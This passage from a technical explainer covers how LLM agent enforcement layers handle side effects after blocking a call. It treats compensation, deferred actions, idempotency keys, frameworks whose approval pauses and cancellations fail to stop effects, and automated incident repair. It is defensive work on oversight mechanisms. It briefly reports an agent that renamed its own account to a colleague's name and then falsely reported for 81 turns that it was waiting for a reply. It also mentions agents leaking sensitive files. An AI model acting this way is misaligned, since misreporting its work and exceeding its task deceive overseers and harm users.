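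Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their results don't cover agents that have already changed something. AgentLTL's tools only perform arithmetic, so no run made changes that needed rolling back, and the soft-block figures measure only lost answers. They warn that ending a run partway through a transaction, or blocking a call that has already had an effect, can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

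The options depend on when the layer catches the violation:

- Before any effect: the agent proposes to charge the wrong card and has changed nothing yet. The layer can refuse the call or end the run, and the only loss is the agent's work.
- Midway through a linked series: the agent has charged the customer, and the layer refuses the next call, which would have issued the ticket. The refusal may be correct, but the customer has now paid for nothing.
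- While a call is in progress: the agent has sent the charge, and a timeout or cancellation arrives before the reply. Nobody knows yet whether the customer has paid.
- After the effect: a check on the result finds that the agent charged the wrong customer. It is too late to block the charge, so only a further action can help.

### A charge without a ticket

Suppose an airline's agent charges a customer 400 dollars and then tries to issue the ticket. A rule requires a passport number for international flights, and the booking has none, so the layer refuses the call. Each response leaves a different state:

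| Response | State it leaves | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Customer charged, no ticket, no agent running | Somebody has to find the charge and finish or reverse the booking |
| Plain block | Customer charged, no ticket, agent still running | The agent has to get the passport number and issue the ticket, or arrange a refund |
| Override | Customer charged, ticket issued without a passport number | Somebody has to add the number before the flight |
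| Refund | Charge and refund both on the customer's statement, no ticket | The customer has to wait for the money and book again, perhaps at a higher fare |
| Handover to a person | Customer charged, no ticket until the person acts | The person has to finish or reverse the booking before the seat or fare expires |

The plain block works best here if the agent can ask the customer for the number. If the airline has stopped selling the flight, no correction will make the ticket acceptable, and the agent should move on to the refund. An override makes sense only if someone can add the number later.

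The hard stop leaves the customer worst off, because the agent can neither finish the booking nor explain the problem. Stopping may still be right if an attacker has manipulated the agent. In that case, ordinary software outside the model can issue the refund after the run ends, so the operator can stop the agent and still repair the damage.

A refund is also a tool call, and a rule can block it. If an agent is blocked partway through a booking, and refunds above 300 dollars need approval from a manager who is unavailable, the agent can neither complete the booking nor reverse it. For each call the enforcement layer might refuse, designers should therefore check that the agent would still have a permitted way to finish the task or undo it.

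In this example, the airline could have avoided the problem by checking for the passport number before charging the customer. It could also have reserved the money first, since many card systems let a seller authorise a payment and capture it (take the money) later. The agent could authorise 400 dollars, issue the ticket and then capture the payment. If the layer refused the ticket, the airline would cancel the authorisation, although the customer might be unable to spend that money for a few days. Neither approach covers every case, because a flight can sell out between the check and the ticket.

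### Restoring a saved state

The most direct remedy is to restore a saved copy. Before a risky call, software copies whatever the call could change, such as a folder or a database. If a later check finds a violation, the software restores the copy. It also has to return the agent's context to the same point, or the agent will rely on changes that no longer exist.

Restoring an old copy works well for files in a workspace that only the agent uses. It works less well for shared systems, because restoring a shop's database would also erase the orders other customers have placed since the copy was made. It can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a payment recorded by the bank or an email in the recipient's inbox.

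Wang and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a recorded run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

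Restoring the agent can cause new damage. If software returns the airline's agent to the moment before the charge, the agent no longer has a record of the charge and may charge the customer again. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that agents restored by current frameworks can repeat committed actions, including payments. The software therefore needs to keep its record of side effects outside the state it restores.

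Wang and colleagues report that in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Claude annotated, restoring the agent's state to just before the original mistake would have been enough. In another 56, the mistake was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the mistake had spread to shared state that a local restore does not reach.

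Someone also has to notice that a restore is necessary. By the study's assessment, saved states would have both detected the mistake and reached the affected state in only one run. Nobody reran the tasks with a restore to check these judgments. The runs were mostly question answering and programming in sandboxes, with no harm to outside systems, so a restore might rescue a smaller share of runs by agents that make payments.

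### Compensation

When software can't restore the old state, it can sometimes take a new action that offsets the earlier one. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a systematic way to do this in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with database transactions that run for a long time and make other users wait. Their solution was to split a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Every step except the last has a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences happens:

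T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

In the first sequence, every step succeeds. In the second, the series fails after step j and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For the airline, the steps might be reserving a seat, charging the customer and issuing the ticket. If the layer blocks the last step, the software refunds the charge and then releases the seat.

Compensation doesn't undo all the effects of an action. While the agent held the seat, another customer may have seen a full flight and booked elsewhere. The airline may also lose the card fee. For a sent email, the best compensation is usually a second email with a correction, but the recipient will still know any secret they read in the first.

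A compensating step can also fail. If the payment provider is down, the software has to retry the refund until it succeeds or pass the case to a person, and it must make sure retrying doesn't refund the customer twice.

The steps of a saga are written in advance, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it goes. To make compensation possible for an agent, each tool's developer can specify an action that offsets a call to the tool, and the layer can record every completed call with the details that action needs, such as the identifier of the original charge for a refund. Ordinary software can then work backwards through the record and compensate for each call, even if the agent's run has ended.

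Sometimes it is better to finish the task than to undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem also described forward recovery, in which the system resumes from a saved point and completes the remaining steps. If only a passport number is missing, it is much better to get the number and issue the ticket than to refund the customer and start again. It also helps to put the steps that are hardest to reverse at the end. If an agent emails the customer "Your ticket is booked" before issuing the ticket, and the ticket then can't be issued, no compensating step can unsend the email.

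Khan mentions two systems that apply these ideas to agents. SagaLLM adds compensation to multi-agent planning and assumes a suitable compensating action exists. Atomix treats tool calls as transactions. It delays the effects it can hold back and, if the transaction fails, compensates for those that have already happened.

### Holding effects back

The layer can avoid some repairs by delaying side effects. When the agent proposes an email, the layer queues it instead of sending it. The agent carries on, and the layer then checks all the queued actions together and releases them only if every check passes. If a check fails, the layer discards the queue and nothing outside has changed. Delaying is the most useful remedy for email, because no one can reliably recall a sent message.

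As with the edit automata discussed earlier, the agent gets stuck if it needs the result of a delayed call. It can draft a confirmation email without sending it, but it can't put a ticket number in the email until the airline has issued the ticket.

Releasing the queue also takes separate steps. If the layer releases the payment and the ticketing service then fails, the customer has again paid without getting a ticket. A queue therefore makes a rule less likely to interrupt a linked series of calls, but it doesn't make calls to different companies succeed or fail together.

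Queued actions can also become outdated. Khan points out that while one action waits, the agent can keep reading records and making plans that the eventual decision will overturn. A fare may also change between the agent queuing a payment and the layer releasing it, so the layer should check the facts again just before release.

### Unknown outcomes and safe retries

Suppose the agent sends the 400-dollar charge and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may never have reached the payment provider, the provider may still be processing it, or the payment may have succeeded and the reply got lost. If the agent assumes failure and tries again, it may charge the customer twice. If it assumes success, it may issue a ticket that nobody has paid for. Issuing a refund is no safer, because the payment may not have gone through.

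Two benchmarks cited by Wang and colleagues suggest that this problem is common. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress or had been delivered again in 56% to 74% of episodes.

Payment services often handle this with a unique request identifier, also called an idempotency key. The software creates an identifier for the charge and sends it with the request. The provider stores the identifier with the outcome. If the same identifier arrives again, the provider returns the stored outcome instead of charging again. According to Wang and colleagues, attaching an identifier to every write in LIMBO lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The 28% rate is below the range for leading models, so it evidently comes from a different set of runs.

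Identifiers are harder to get right with agents than with ordinary programs. An ordinary program resends the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may change its wording or format. If the software derives the identifier from the text, the retry can get a new identifier, and the provider will then treat it as a new charge.

Khan describes three ways to create identifiers. A developer can name the intended action, such as a refund for a particular order. Software can calculate a fingerprint of the call's arguments, or it can use the agent framework's call identifier if that identifier stays the same when the framework repeats a step.

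An identifier based on the intended action seems safest for an agent, because it doesn't depend on the model's wording. It still has to be specific enough to distinguish separate actions. If a customer buys two tickets at 400 dollars each, an identifier based only on the customer and the amount would make the second charge look like a duplicate. Including the booking number and the passenger would distinguish the charges.

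Identifiers make it safe to repeat a request, but the layer may still need to find out what happened. A sensible procedure for the dropped connection would be:

1. Record the charge as "outcome unknown" and block calls that depend on it, such as issuing the ticket.
2. Ask the payment provider for any charge with that identifier.
3. If the provider reports a completed charge, record it and let the agent continue.
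4. If the provider has no record, send the request again with the same identifier. The first request could still be on its way, so a new identifier might lead to two charges.
5. If the provider supports neither identifiers nor a search, pass the case to a person.

Retrying with the same identifier shows whether the customer has paid, but not whether the payment was correct. If the agent charged the wrong amount, the retry will confirm that amount, and the airline will still have to compensate for the error. The procedure is even weaker for email. A mail server's log can show whether a message was sent, but the only way to correct a sent message is to send another.

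### Whether frameworks stop when told to

All of this assumes that a paused or cancelled call really stops. Khan tested this in six agent frameworks, using small workflows without a language model so that only the framework could fail. Each workflow recorded exactly when a simulated side effect happened, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

The tests covered four expectations. No side effect should happen while a run waits for approval, and an action that a person rejects should never happen. Resuming a run should not repeat an action. Nothing further should take effect after a cancellation or timeout. None of the six frameworks met all four.

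| Framework | Effect during an approval pause | Effect repeated after resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a background thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a background thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a background thread | Yes |
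| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a background thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before a call | Not tested | Yes | The program waits past the deadline, and the effect happens |

LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework have no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. OpenAI's kit avoids one form of the timeout problem by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt.

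The failures during approval pauses happened when one branch of a workflow paused to ask for approval while another branch in the same step carried out its side effect. By the time a person could reject anything, the side effect had already happened. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this occurs. All 577 effects that shared a step with the approval request took place during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same branch.

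An approval therefore did hold back whatever came directly after it. The risk comes from actions requested in the same step, which an operator might also expect the pause to stop. In the airline example, a pause before the ticket would not stop a charge requested in the same step. Requiring separate approval for each consequential call should help, but the random workflows did not test this because each had only one approval, and Khan also found public bug reports about workflows with several approvals pending.

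Repeated effects have a different cause. When a LangGraph run resumes after an approval, the framework restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step charges the customer and then asks for approval to issue the ticket, resuming it charges the customer again. In the random workflows, effects in steps that had already finished happened only once, so developers can avoid this failure by putting the charge in its own step.

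Cancellation failed because stopping the main program doesn't necessarily stop work it has handed to a background thread. The program reports the run as cancelled, but the thread still completes the payment. Tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them.

Switching to a more robust workflow engine solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which keeps a durable record of completed work. Temporal did not repeat a completed action after a restart, but parallel actions still ran during an approval pause, and some calls took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal documents this behaviour for cancellations and timeouts, and does not guarantee that waiting in one branch will stop the others.

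### How often the failure would occur

A framework can let a parallel action through only if the agent requests actions in parallel. In ten tasks that Khan wrote to make this possible, GPT-4o requested a consequential action alongside a harmless one in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Khan then ran four models in a LangGraph workflow on the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the model requested both actions together, and each time the consequential action took effect during the pause. The workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so the result confirms the timing problem but does not show that models bypass an approval placed on the action itself.

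More natural tasks gave mixed results. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude requested 71 sets of calls that included a consequential action, and none of these sets also included a harmless look-up. But GPT-4o requested several consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets. In five other tasks that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. The frequency of the problem therefore seems to depend greatly on the task, and newer models may behave differently.

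These tests simulated the side effects. Khan also ran one demonstration with a real web request, which reached a test server on the same machine about half a second before a scripted rejection.

### A gate that every side effect has to pass

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that controls side effects from outside the agent framework. Before a tool performs an outside action, a small piece of code around the tool asks the gate for permission. The gate identifies the action by its run and a unique identifier, then makes four checks in order:

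1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives. Otherwise, it releases it.

The framework can still run branches in parallel or leave a thread running after a cancellation, but the gate now refuses the late action. With the gate in place, none of Khan's 1,200 runs with the four models produced an effect during the pause. The gate also prevented the failures found in each of the six frameworks.

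The gate adds little delay. A request to it typically took about 0.05 milliseconds when it kept its records only in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it saved each decision to disk in batches. In 20 simulated retail conversations, the agent made 20 changes through the gate, which released all of them with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change. The final outcome differed from the run without the gate in eight conversations, and in three of those it was better with the gate. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

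Most of the effort goes into finding and connecting the tools. The Python code around a tool takes only 22 lines, but a developer has to apply it to every tool that can change something, and any forgotten tool bypasses the gate. Khan also tested operating-system restrictions that allow the agent's tools to contact only the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of silently making a payment. If the gate is unavailable, the tools must not act, so an outage stops all side effects until somebody restores the gate.

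SoundGate doesn't undo anything. If it releases the 400-dollar charge and a person then rejects the ticket, the charge stands and the airline still has to refund it. Khan makes the same point about two-part payments, where rejecting the capture leaves the earlier authorisation in place.

The gate leaves another gap because it marks an action as released before the tool performs it. If the tool crashes in between, the gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, although no charge took place. The gate therefore ensures that a charge happens at most once, but the operator has to ask the payment provider whether it happened at all.

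### Repairing damage after the agent has acted

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system for handling violations that earlier checks did not prevent. After each tool call, AIR selects the rules that apply to that tool. Each rule describes an incident in plain language and lists the steps that should repair it. For example, one rule covers an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The repair is to delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files remain there.

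The agent judges whether the incident has happened, using its latest results and tools for inspecting the environment. If it has, the agent carries out the repair with its ordinary tools. AIR then has the agent end the original task and write a rule to block similar plans in future. In the ticket example, such a system could refund the customer, but it wouldn't go on to finish the booking.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with agents based on GPT-5, using human-written rules for known types of risk. They assessed by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the repair had worked. The table combines their results by type of agent.

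| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Incidents they counted as repairable | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 | 122 (100%) |
| Simulated household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 143 | 134 (94%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 47 | 43 (91%) |

The coding agent's perfect repair rate covers only 122 of its 567 incidents. Xiao and colleagues treated the other 445 as irreversible and measured only whether AIR could prevent them from happening again. These incidents included deleting sensitive files, reading them and posting them online. Some were flaws in code the agent had written, such as a faulty search pattern, so "irreversible" here covers more than damage to outside systems. Even so, the results show that repair depends heavily on the kind of incident. Deleting an unwanted copy of a file is easy, but it doesn't undo the disclosure if someone outside has already read it.

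Repair also takes time. In the household tasks, AIR took about 9 seconds to detect an incident and another 22 to repair it, while the agent's own work took 21 seconds. Half a minute is a long time if the agent has started a microwave with a fork inside. It is better to check such actions before the call and keep AIR as a backup.

The checks slow down harmless work too. Safe household tasks took 44% longer with AIR, and safe browser tasks took 40% longer. AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of the browser tasks. Even with no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true rate could be several percent.

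None of the recovery results described here comes from a live payment or booking service. Xiao and colleagues used benchmark tasks, Khan's only real request went to a local server, and none of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed harmed an outside system. A real service may show an outdated status, reject a cancellation after the deadline, or take days to settle a refund. An operator can test some of this behaviour in a payment provider's test environment, including what happens when the connection drops just after a charge.

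The written repair steps need the same testing. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rules instead, the repair rate fell to 89% in the household tasks and 85% in the browser tasks, partly because the model sometimes prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file when no copy existed. A person should therefore test each repair before the agent is allowed to take the action that the repair is supposed to reverse.
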